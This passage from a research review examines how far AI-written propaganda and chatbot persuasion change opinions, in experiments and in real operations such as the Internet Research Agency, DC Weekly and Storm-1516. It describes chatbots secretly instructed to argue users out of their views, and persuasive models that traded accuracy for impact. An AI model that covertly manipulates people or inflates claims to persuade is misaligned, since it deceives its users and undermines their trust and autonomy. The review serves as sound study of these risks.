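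The German researcher Josef Holnburger also concluded in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* (2026) that the viral charts were misleading, but said the attack could still have consequences. America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), a tracker devoted to the rumour, rated its credibility "low" on 12 October. The rating would rise to "mixed" if independent data showed a drop in posting, to "credible" if researchers tied that drop to the strikes, and to "confirmed" only if platforms linked named operations to Yandex. Even then, the evidence would show where the accounts had been running but wouldn't show whether they had changed anyone's vote.

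OpenAI noted in its October 2024 report that, of the cases it described, the deception that spread furthest on social media and drew the most press interest was a hoax about AI use, not a real use of AI.

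## How much does AI-written persuasion change minds in experiments?

Investigators can seldom compare people who saw an operation's material with similar people who did not. Researchers can make that comparison in experiments, by showing AI-written material to some volunteers and then asking all of them the same questions. The effects are often large. But in most of these studies, the volunteers given the material are certain to see it, whereas most disclosed operations struggled to get anyone to look at theirs.

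### How a survey experiment works

Suppose researchers want to test how well articles persuade people of the false claim that the desalination plant will poison the fishing grounds. They recruit 1,500 adults online and randomly assign them to three groups of 500. The control group reads an article about gardening, the second group reads an AI-written article making the claim, and the third reads one by the firm's staff making the same claim. Everyone then says whether they agree that the plant would harm fishing. In the control group, 150 people (30%) agree, compared with 210 (42%) of those who read the AI article and 205 (41%) of those who read the staff article.

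The AI article's persuasive effect is the 12-percentage-point difference between its readers and the control group. Because the computer chose who read what, each group should contain about the same mix of anglers, council supporters and people who distrust what they read online, so the article is the only systematic difference between the groups. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error from chance is about six points either way, so the true effect is probably between 6 and 18 points.

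Uplift is the difference in persuasive effect between the AI article and the staff article. In this example it is one point, far too small to distinguish from zero. An experiment without a human-written version can show that AI persuades people, but not that an operation gains anything by using AI instead of human writers.

Points also mean different things in different studies. In the invented example, they measure the share of people who agree. Other researchers ask for a rating from 0 to 100 and report how far the average moved. A ten-point move in that average could mean that everyone shifted by ten points or that one person in ten went from one end of the scale to the other.

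### Propaganda articles

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six short articles from covert campaigns by Iran or Russia and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write its own versions. They surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. Each respondent read articles on two of the topics and gave opinions on the other four without reading anything, as a control.

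Among respondents who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3 was therefore persuasive, but slightly less so than the original. Most of the gap closed when a person removed the two of 18 GPT-3 articles that didn't make the intended claim. With a better-written prompt and the best of three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda. That figure is inflated because the researchers chose the best articles based on which had persuaded the most respondents. An operator would need a test audience to do the same.

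The choice of claims probably helped too. One was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Few respondents would have had a firm view on this, and they answered right after reading an article that asserted it. But AI-written text can also shift opinions on subjects people already argue about. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 4,829 participants, which found changes in attitudes to policies including an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax.

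### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a real influence operation that switched to AI partway through. The site posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian network that spread false stories about Ukraine, including the one about Zelenskyy's yachts. Until 20 September 2023, its operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the partisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. After that, they had an OpenAI model rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is clear because the copying stopped then and an article from that day carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

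The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as in the site's busier months before it. Output had dropped in the two months just before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have made the rise look bigger. The site also covered a wider range of topics after the switch. To test persuasiveness, they showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawing on ten from each period. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The copied articles did slightly better, but the gap could be due to chance, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

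The operators therefore got more than twice as many articles with no clear loss of persuasiveness. This is unusually direct evidence that AI helped a real operation, but the gain was in output. The older articles were also fairly hard to improve on, because professional partisan writers had written them. Operators who had been writing their own clumsy English might gain more from AI. Wack and colleagues also could not rule out that something else in the operation changed at the same time.

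The survey does not show that anyone read the extra articles. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated the yacht story, but that was one of more than a dozen stories the operators had carefully invented. The rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site carrying those stories look genuine.

### Conversations with a chatbot

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

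A conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinions about ten points more than no persuasion did, while a 200-word message from the same model moved them about seven points more. This contradicts a smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of facts, or what looked like facts. A prompt telling the model to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a prompt that only told it to be as persuasive as it could. But when the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9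 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points, but that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The researchers also gave a small model that anyone can download extra help in choosing persuasive replies. Its effect rose from about six points to nine, matching a much larger commercial model from August 2024. Covert operators who run models on their own computers would therefore lose little persuasiveness.

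People are harder to persuade about presidential candidates. In experiments published in Nature in December 2025, a team led by Hause Lin randomly assigned 2,306 US citizens to a chatbot arguing for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. After about six minutes, Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris bot had moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump bot had moved just over two points towards him, Smithsonian Magazine reported. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to ten points.

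The largest shift came when 500 people talked to the bots about a much less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. This fits the GPT-3 study, which found large effects on obscure claims. David Rand, a senior author, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that the US result was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts.

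### AI against skilled human persuaders

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, which found that AI was on average about as persuasive as humans. Newer models have been more persuasive than humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models from several companies with human persuaders in text conversations about British policies. The humans given the most advantages were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

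| Persuader | Average shift, in points, compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Online crowd workers picked at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
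| AI without limits | About 13 |

None of the human persuaders reliably beat the AI. Its advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Once the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The limited version is a better guide to how much AI would help a covert campaign, because a fake persona has to write like a person. It would lose the advantage of long, instant replies but would still be about twice as persuasive as a random crowd worker. Few operators can hire champion debaters, so AI would mainly give them cheap access to skill they could not otherwise afford.

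The researchers also had AI compete with canvassers to raise money for the charity Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, although their firm had spent seven years fundraising for that charity.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

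In September 2025 and March 2026, a related team tested whether AI can get people to take political action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) assigned British adults to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Participants chatted with a model for about seven minutes and could then sign the petition with their own name and email address. The team collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a control group that chatted with AI about a neutral subject.

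The versions of the AI that changed attitudes more did not reliably collect more signatures. In the first experiment, the researchers compared 15 combinations of model and prompt and found a correlation of 0.05 between the two effects, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second, they compared eight persuasion strategies and found a correlation of 0.18, which was also indistinguishable from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their attitudes but the worst of the eight at getting signatures.

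This is weaker evidence of a split than it sounds. Fifteen and eight data points are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the eight strategies raised signing by fairly similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points, leaving little variation to explain. The correlation also compares versions of the AI, so we can't tell from it whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

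A separate analysis found that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. An operation that wanted a crowd at a rally, as the Internet Research Agency did in Houston, might therefore succeed by mobilizing people who already agreed with it, with almost no change in opinion polls. However, attending a rally takes much more time than signing a petition, so the result may not carry over.

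### How people judge campaigns that use AI

Participants in these studies had agreed to talk to somebody. Outside a study, people can refuse, and they may resent being approached by a machine. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described a campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain, about an issue each respondent considered highly important. They randomly varied whether the contact was described as coming from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether its stated purpose was to inform or to persuade.

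In both the United States and Britain, respondents rated the AI version worse on five of the six measures. They found it less acceptable, less beneficial and a greater threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. They were also more inclined to avoid future campaign contact and viewed the organisation responsible less favourably. They were not consistently less willing to take part when AI was used. Respondents also rated open persuasion worse than information, on five measures in the United States and all six in Britain.

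Respondents only judged a description, so the study measures disapproval before any contact with a chatbot. Covert operators avoid that disapproval as long as nobody finds out, because they hide who is talking and why. Legitimate campaigns that disclose their use of AI face it immediately. Suspicion may also make the messages less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with short ChatGPT conversations about economic misconceptions.

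### How quickly the effects fade

Most experiments measure opinions within minutes of the message. When researchers went back to participants later, most of the effect had usually gone.

| Effect of a conversation | Time since | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British political opinions (2025) | One month | 36–42% of the original effect |
| Chatbots on US candidate preference (2025) | One month | About a third |
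| AI on British policy opinions (2026) | 5–10 months | 1.9 points of 12.9 |
| Human persuaders on the same opinions (2026) | 5–10 months | 0.4 points of 7.3, indistinguishable from zero |
| AI and canvassers on charity donations (2026) | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect on a new donation |

The US figure comes from News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. In the 2026 follow-up, which covers a longer period than earlier ones, some of the AI's effect on policy opinions remained. How long an opinion lasts matters less if someone acts on it immediately, for example by signing a petition.

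### From paid surveys to ordinary life

Researchers pay their participants, who therefore read messages they would normally scroll past. The conversations in the debaters study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that such sustained engagement is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Most of the disclosed operations published tweets, comments and articles, which resemble the static messages in these studies more than the chats.

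Participants also hear only one side, whereas in a real debate opponents and journalists reply. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. The model could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. The conversations promoting a conspiracy had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, which matters for operators who depend on real people to pass a story on.

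*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) is the best test of AI persuasion in ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot app and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned some of the voters to a version with hidden instructions. For eight weeks, this version argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used the ordinary chatbot throughout. A third did too, but finished with a single conversation in which a bot openly argued against their view, as in a standard survey experiment.

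Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. In a ballot on a $1,500 monthly payment, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion would have shifted it by one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

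Limited exposure explains part of the gap. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. But the estimated effect on users whom the arguments reached was only twice as large, at 0.068. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation about basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. Timing mattered too, because the open conversation took place just before the final questions, while some users had last seen a hidden argument weeks earlier.

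Some users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than users of the ordinary version did, and were slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it.

The researchers in this experiment were imitating a company that secretly slants its own chatbot, and they told the chatbot to be restrained, whereas an influence operation's fake citizen on X can argue as forcefully as the operator likes. But their chatbot had a regular audience from the start, which most disclosed operations never acquired, and participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week. If persuasion mostly failed under those conditions, an effect measured in a survey is a poor estimate of what a typical fake account achieves, even before accounting for the account's reach.

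### Could experiments understate the effect?

Most of these studies test a single exposure, while a campaign can reach the same person many times. Goldstein and colleagues pointed out that AI lets propagandists produce many articles that tell one story in different words. People tend to rate a claim as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* discusses how AI could strengthen campaigns that rely on repetition. The Rybar tweets used this tactic, with six accounts posting different versions of one message.

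The eight-week experiment offers some evidence against a large effect from repetition. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up, and users with the most natural openings for the subject were no more affected than those with the fewest. But even the users with the most openings averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks, and those with the fewest averaged about 0.8, so the experiment hardly tested heavy repetition.

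Personalisation has also added little so far. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information such as a participant's age, party and reasons for their opinion, which added only 0.43 points on average. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. However, participants in both studies had no prior relationship with the AI, and a form filled in at the start of a survey provides much less information than someone learns about a friend over months of private messages.

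Secrecy might also help operators. Most participants in these studies knew they were taking part in research, and those in the Nature experiments knew the chatbot was trying to change their vote. Someone who thinks they are talking to a neighbour has less reason to be suspicious. Velez and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect among users who trusted the chatbot than among those who did not (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), though the difference could be due to chance.

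None of these experiments tests the effect of a fake friend who talks to one person every day for a year, which is the case that would most worry someone who isn't reassured by low reach. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve such an experiment.

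## What have real campaigns changed, and how can that be estimated?

A campaign's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which researchers call the counterfactual. They cannot observe the counterfactual, so they estimate it from something they can observe, such as similar people who did not see the material.

Suppose opposition to the hypothetical desalination plant rises from 30% to 36% of residents while the fake accounts are active. If opposition also rises from 30% to 35% in a similar town that the firm left alone, perhaps because a plant elsewhere went over budget, the campaign probably accounts for about one of the six points, although the firm would tell its client that it had caused all six.

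Comparing residents who saw the posts with residents who did not would be no more reliable. The anglers saw the most posts because they belong to the anglers' group, and many of them probably disliked the plant already. A survey would show more opposition among people who had seen the posts even if the posts had changed nobody's mind.

Random assignment solves this problem in an experiment, but researchers who study real campaigns need a substitute. Some survey the same people twice and check whether those who came across the material changed more than the others. Some track a conversation for several weeks before and after a false story appears and compare the two periods. Others look for a natural experiment, in which something interrupts a campaign for reasons unrelated to its target.

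### Russian trolls and American Twitter users

Two surveys have tested whether the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll farm", changed the views of Americans on Twitter. They cover 2016 and 2017, long before ChatGPT, so they provide no evidence on whether AI makes such campaigns more effective.

In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) thought that the most valid test, sending troll-style messages to real users, would be highly unethical, so they reused a survey from another project. The polling firm YouGov had interviewed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, first in October 2017 and again in November. Twitter later gave the researchers a list of 4,256 accounts that belonged to the agency, which let them identify respondents who had first interacted with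 one of these accounts between the two interviews, for example by liking its tweet or following someone who mentioned it.

There were only 44 such people. The researchers compared them with 1,106 respondents who had not interacted with the accounts, and found no significant difference on any of six measures, which covered changes in hostility towards the other party, political ideology and the political accounts that people followed. To get a larger group, they also used a single question about ideology that YouGov had asked at various times between February 2016 and April 2018. This gave them 213 people who had interacted with the trolls, including 67 who had done so at least three times, and they still found no effect.

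*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) covered the 2016 election. YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans three times between April and late October 2016 and asked them after the election how they had voted. With the respondents' permission, the researchers also collected eight months of posts from every account the respondents followed, 1.2 billion in all, and searched them for material from the agency.

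The researchers estimated that about 63% of American Twitter users, or about 32 million people, had at least one of the agency's posts in their timelines. But 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the median respondent's timeline contained none of the agency's posts. The average respondent's contained about four a day, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians.

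The agency's output was just as uneven, with 1% of its accounts supplying 89% of the content that appeared in respondents' timelines, mostly through retweets by ordinary accounts. The posts went largely to people who already agreed with them. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their timelines as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on the issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes.

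### How large an effect could the surveys have missed?

The main test by Bail and colleagues may have found no effect because there was none, or because the 44 people exposed to the trolls were too few to reveal one. With 44 exposed people, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations either way. In the eight-week chatbot experiment, a single open conversation with a chatbot that argued directly with each person moved attitudes by 0.36. The trolls would have had to be nearly that persuasive for the test to detect their effect reliably. The study's statistical model uses more information than a simple comparison, so its margin may be somewhat narrower.

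The researchers also could not count people who had seen the agency's posts only as retweets, because Twitter deleted ordinary users' retweets along with the agency's original tweets. Eady and colleagues later found that retweets were the main way people saw the agency's posts. Some of the 1,106 people in the comparison group had therefore probably seen them too, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should. Bail and colleagues checked how much the missing data could matter and concluded it was unlikely to change their findings.

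Eady and colleagues tested how large an effect their data could exclude. For 17 of their 18 measures of issue positions and perceived polarisation, they could rule out anything above 0.2 standard deviations. That excludes an effect as strong as the open chatbot conversation's, but not one as weak as the 0.034 that eight weeks of hidden chatbot persuasion produced.

Their estimate for votes is easier to interpret. They estimated that exposure to the agency's posts lowered Trump's vote share among respondents by 0.18 percentage points, compared with nobody seeing them. The 90% interval runs from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. If the top of that interval applied to all of the roughly 51 million American adults then on Twitter, the gain would be about 400,000 people.

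The researchers compared their result with Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, and noted that Hillary Clinton would have needed several more states to win. The study can rule out the popular idea that the trolls swung American Twitter users by several points, but it cannot rule out a shift of about 0.2 points, which was Trump's winning margin in Michigan.

The estimates also rest on very few people, because 1% of the sample is just 15 respondents. Eady and colleagues acknowledged that the result might have been different if the same posts had reached other users. They could also see only what was in a person's timeline, not what the person read.

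Researchers who want to repeat the exercise elsewhere often have less data. *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (2026) reports an attempt to estimate whether political stances spread from user to user. The researchers had no platform records of what people saw, so they could count only posts that users had interacted with, which leaves out anyone who read without interacting. They also had to separate influence from homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others who already share their views.

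### When the trolls took a day off

Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, used the Russian calendar as a natural experiment. The Internet Research Agency's employees worked in shifts and did less on public holidays such as Victory Day and Russia Day, when their English-language tweets fell by about 35%. Few Americans know when these holidays fall, so if American politics looked different on those days, the drop in trolling might be the reason.

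Almond and colleagues examined odds on PredictIt, a betting market open only to Americans, around 15 Russian holidays before the 2016 election. The Democrats' implied chance of winning was about one percentage point higher on the holidays than on the surrounding days, and the Republicans' was about one point lower. The odds did not move on American holidays. Extrapolating to a complete absence of trolling, they estimated a change of about three points.

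This is the main evidence that conflicts with the two surveys, but the conflict is smaller than it appears. A betting price reflects traders' estimate of who will win, and in a close race a tiny change in the expected vote moves that price. If traders thought the final margin could easily be four points away from their best guess, a one-point change in the odds would correspond to a change of about a tenth of a point in the expected margin. An effect that small is well within the interval that Eady and colleagues reported.

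The finding is also fragile because, with only 15 holidays, one coincidence can matter. On Russia Day in 2016, for example, a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. The study found no effect on the general mood of English-language tweets. It also found none on the odds for the 2020 election, although it had data for only eight holidays, all of them years before the vote. And it is hard to see how one quiet day in St Petersburg would affect the judgement of American traders within hours.

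The method's advantage is that it can capture indirect influence. Someone who never saw a troll's tweet may have heard the claim from a friend who did, but a survey that compares exposed with unexposed users counts that person as unexposed. If hearing the claim affected them, the difference between the two groups would understate the campaign's effect.

### Eleven false stories about Zelenskyy

In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) made this point about the surveys of Twitter users. They measured how much of the public conversation a false story took up, rather than whether people who saw it changed their minds.

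Storm-1516 is the Russian-aligned campaign behind the false story about Volodymyr Zelenskyy's yachts. Its operators use narrative laundering, in which they place an invented story online, pay influencers to pass it on, and rely on real users to repeat it. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), the operators process the audio and video with AI, and the stories circulate mainly on X.

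French investigators had attributed at least 65 stories to the campaign between July 2023 and December 2024. Warren and colleagues picked the 11 in which Zelenskyy or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had supposedly bought something extravagant, such as a Bugatti, a French vineyard or Cartier jewellery.

For each story, they tracked the share of X posts about Zelenskyy that contained its keywords, such as "Cartier", in the four weeks before its release, the seven days that began with its release, and the four weeks after that. Using shares matters because the total swings wildly, from about 15,000 posts on the quietest day to about 570,000 during a visit to Washington. Then they estimated:

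share of story *i* in week *t* = *a*ᵢ + *B*ₜ + chance variation

Here *a*ᵢ is the average share for that story in the four weeks before release, which serves as the counterfactual. *B*ₜ is how far the share rose above that baseline in week *t*, averaged over the 11 stories. The researchers applied the same method to Google searches. The table gives the baseline as a percentage and the changes in percentage points. A dagger marks changes that could be due to chance.

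| | X posts with the story's keywords | X posts implying that Zelenskyy is corrupt | Google searches with the story's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before | under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Release week | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| One week later | +0.9 | −0.6† | +2.5 |
| Two weeks later | +1.6† | −0.6† | +0.8 |
| Three weeks later | +0.3† | +2.0† | +0.4† |
| Four weeks later | +0.3† | +0.7† | +0.3† |

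In a story's first week, an average of 7.6% of all X posts about Zelenskyy concerned the invented purchase. Linvill, in a podcast interview with Dean Jackson, called this a share "that any marketing company would be proud of". The average is imprecise because it covers only 11 stories, and the true figure probably lies between about 4% and 11%. X users published around 75,000 posts about Zelenskyy a day over the whole period, so 7.6% of a typical week's posts would be about 40,000.

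A post that mentions a Bugatti might be a joke or a correction, so the researchers also had GPT-4o mini label a random sample of 40,000 posts about Zelenskyy as implying that he was corrupt, debunking that idea or doing neither. The share implying corruption rose from about 10% to 17% in the release week and then fell back. This share would have stayed flat if users had only replaced an old accusation with a new one.

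The model's labels are rough. Two research assistants checked 299 posts by hand and agreed 87% of the time when the model marked a post as implying corruption. But the model found only 58% of the posts they had put in that category. The labels probably understate how common such accusations were, in both ordinary and release weeks.

### What a share of the conversation proves

The keyword results are good evidence that the campaign caused the talk. Posts about Zelenskyy and Cartier jumped from almost nothing in the week the story was released, and there would have been no reason for that jump without Storm-1516. The corruption results are weaker evidence because Zelenskyy's opponents have other reasons to call him corrupt, and the operators choose when to release a story. If they tend to release stories when Western aid is in the news, some of the rise would have happened anyway. Talk of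 corruption also jumped several times in weeks with no new story.

The figures are counts of posts rather than people, and some of the posts came from the campaign itself. Meduza reported that the X account Johnny Midnight had published almost 60 fake stories, more than any other X account, and had over 630,000 followers. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) found that the most active account spreading the campaign's material had averaged over 325 posts a day since 2023, and that almost 94% of its posts in 2026 were retweets. That looks like automation, although the account may have behaved differently during the period the Clemson researchers studied.

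Warren and colleagues repeated their analysis without the fifth of users with the fewest followers, a group likely to include many bots, and the effect did not shrink. This check would miss bots with many followers. The Google searches are better evidence that real people heard about the Bugatti, because an operator who wants to flood X has little reason to fake searches. But the search data are relative scores, so they do not show how many people searched, and some searchers were probably checking a story they doubted.

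These findings don't measure belief, since users who already thought Zelenskyy was corrupt could have produced the entire rise in posts, and their readers might already have agreed with them. Warren and colleagues observed that support for Ukraine had fallen among Republican-leaning Americans over two years but not among Democrats. A successful campaign could explain that, but so could Republican voters following their own party's politicians, and the researchers did not claim to have established a cause.

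They also argued that the results show fact-checking is weak, because posts implying corruption outnumbered debunking posts by more than 27 to one. But fact-checkers had covered nearly every story, so there was no comparable group of unchecked stories. The rise might have been larger without the fact-checks.

Their estimate for the whole campaign seems too high. They calculated that if its other stories did as well as these 11, it influenced roughly 7 to 10% of the conversation about its targets throughout the 18 months, because it released nearly one story a week. But the stories had many targets, and only 21 of the 65 concerned Zelenskyy or his wife. If each of those 21 took up 7.6% of the conversation in its first week and about 1% in the next, their average share over the 78 weeks would be 2 to 3%.

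The study also cannot isolate AI's contribution, because it does not compare stories made with and without AI. Its only finding about the tools is that a campaign that uses AI and also pays influencers with large followings can get people talking for about a week.

### Multiplying reach by effect

Since nobody has measured how many minds a disclosed AI-enabled operation changed, the best available substitute is to combine its reach with the effects found in experiments:

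people changed = people exposed × share who pay attention × effect × share of the effect that lasts

A post with 150,000 views, about as many as the most popular of the Rybar tweets, would persuade 500 people (150,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 × ⅓) under these illustrative assumptions: every view is a different person, half of them read the post, reading it moves 2% of readers to the operators' position, and a third of the effect lasts. Under the same assumptions, 3 million people would have to see the post for it to persuade 10,000.

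Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand applied this kind of calculation to Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines, combining the posts' persuasiveness with the number of people who had seen them. MIT Sloan (2024) reported that misleading posts without a fact-checker's warning persuaded a smaller share of the people who saw them than flagged falsehoods did, but had a far larger audience. As a result, their estimated effect on vaccine scepticism was 46 times as large, a figure also given in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. Much of this content came from mainstream news sources, and none of it need have been part of an influence operation. For influence operations, this means that a mildly persuasive story in a popular newspaper can matter more than a very persuasive one that few people read.

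The table below replaces each illustrative input in turn with low and high values, mostly from published research, while keeping the other three fixed.

| Input | Illustrative value | Low value | People changed | High value | People changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 150,000 | 50,000, if each person accounts for three views | 167 | 150,000, if every view is a different person | 500 |
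| Share who pay attention | 50% | 4%, roughly the share of exposed Twitter users who reacted to the Internet Research Agency's posts | 40 | 100%, as in a paid survey | 1,000 |
| Effect | 2 points | 0.7 points, from research on online adverts and campaign videos | 175 | 19 points, from GPT-3's propaganda on unfamiliar claims | 4,750 |
| Share that lasts | One third | 15%, from AI conversations 5 to 10 months later | 225 | 42%, from AI conversations one month later | 630 |

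The 4% comes from dividing the 1.4 million Twitter users who interacted with the agency's content by the 32 million who potentially saw it. It is a lower bound on the share who paid attention, because most people who read a post do not react to it.

If every input takes its low value, the post changes about two people's minds, and if every input takes its high value, it changes about 12,000. Neither extreme is likely, because all the guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. A reasonable range is a few dozen to a few thousand people. The estimate depends most on the size of the effect, which varies greatly by subject. It is far easier to convince readers that Saudi Arabia promised to pay for a border wall than to get them to vote for another candidate.

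The estimate is much more certain when the audience is small. Another tweet from the Rybar batch had 57 views, and even with every input set to its high value, it would have changed fewer than five people.

The formula can also help interpret the surveys of Twitter users. If the illustrative inputs applied to the 32 million Americans who potentially saw the Internet Research Agency's posts, the agency would have changed about 107,000 people, or 0.2% of American Twitter users. Eady and colleagues could not have detected a change that small, so their null result is compatible with a campaign that changed 100,000 people or nobody.

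### Where the formula goes wrong

A survey experiment measures a message's effect on people who have read it, so the calculation has to allow for those who would scroll past. A field study of an advert usually measures the effect on everyone who was supposed to see it, including those who ignored it, so adjusting for attention again would count inattention twice. A calculation that uses a field figure, such as the 0.7 points, should therefore set attention at 100%, which raises the 175 in the table to 350.

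Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, made a working copy of TikTok and recruited more than 8,500 Americans to use it for four minutes. Most participants could skip any video, as on the real app. Some feeds mixed entertainment with videos by pro-China influencers, others mixed it with Chinese state media, and a control group saw only entertainment. The influencers' videos improved people's opinion of China and the state media videos worsened it, although people watched both kinds for about as long.

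The influencers are not necessarily part of an influence operation, since many may make the videos just for income, and participants knew in advance that they might see Chinese government content. But the formula assumes that persuasion always works in the operators' favour, and the result casts doubt on that. State media with millions of views could have reduced support for China, in which case a smaller audience would have been better for its operators.

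The formula also does not account for people who already agree. Strong Republicans received most of the Internet Research Agency's posts and could hardly be converted to Trump, so an effect measured on a cross-section of the public would overstate the posts' effect on them. If readers repeat a story to friends or a newspaper prints it, the calculation must also include each new audience, or it will understate the total.

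Estimating AI's uplift requires doing the whole calculation twice, once for the AI-written post and once for a human-written version. Suppose the human version would also have had 150,000 views, but would have persuaded 1.5 readers in 100 instead of 2. It would have persuaded 375 people, so AI added 125. If the human version would have been equally persuasive, AI added nobody. AI could also increase the number of posts, but that matters only if people read the extra ones, and the evidence from the Russian-linked site DC Weekly covers only the number of articles.

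For operators, the practical difficulty is usually reaching people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) uses two survey experiments and a real-world simulation exercise to compare the cost of persuading voters by chatbot and by ordinary campaigning. It estimates that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people to talk to them, against $100 for traditional methods. But the researchers concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies, because it is hard to get large numbers of people into such conversations. They expected the risk to grow as more people use chatbots.

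### Simulated campaigns

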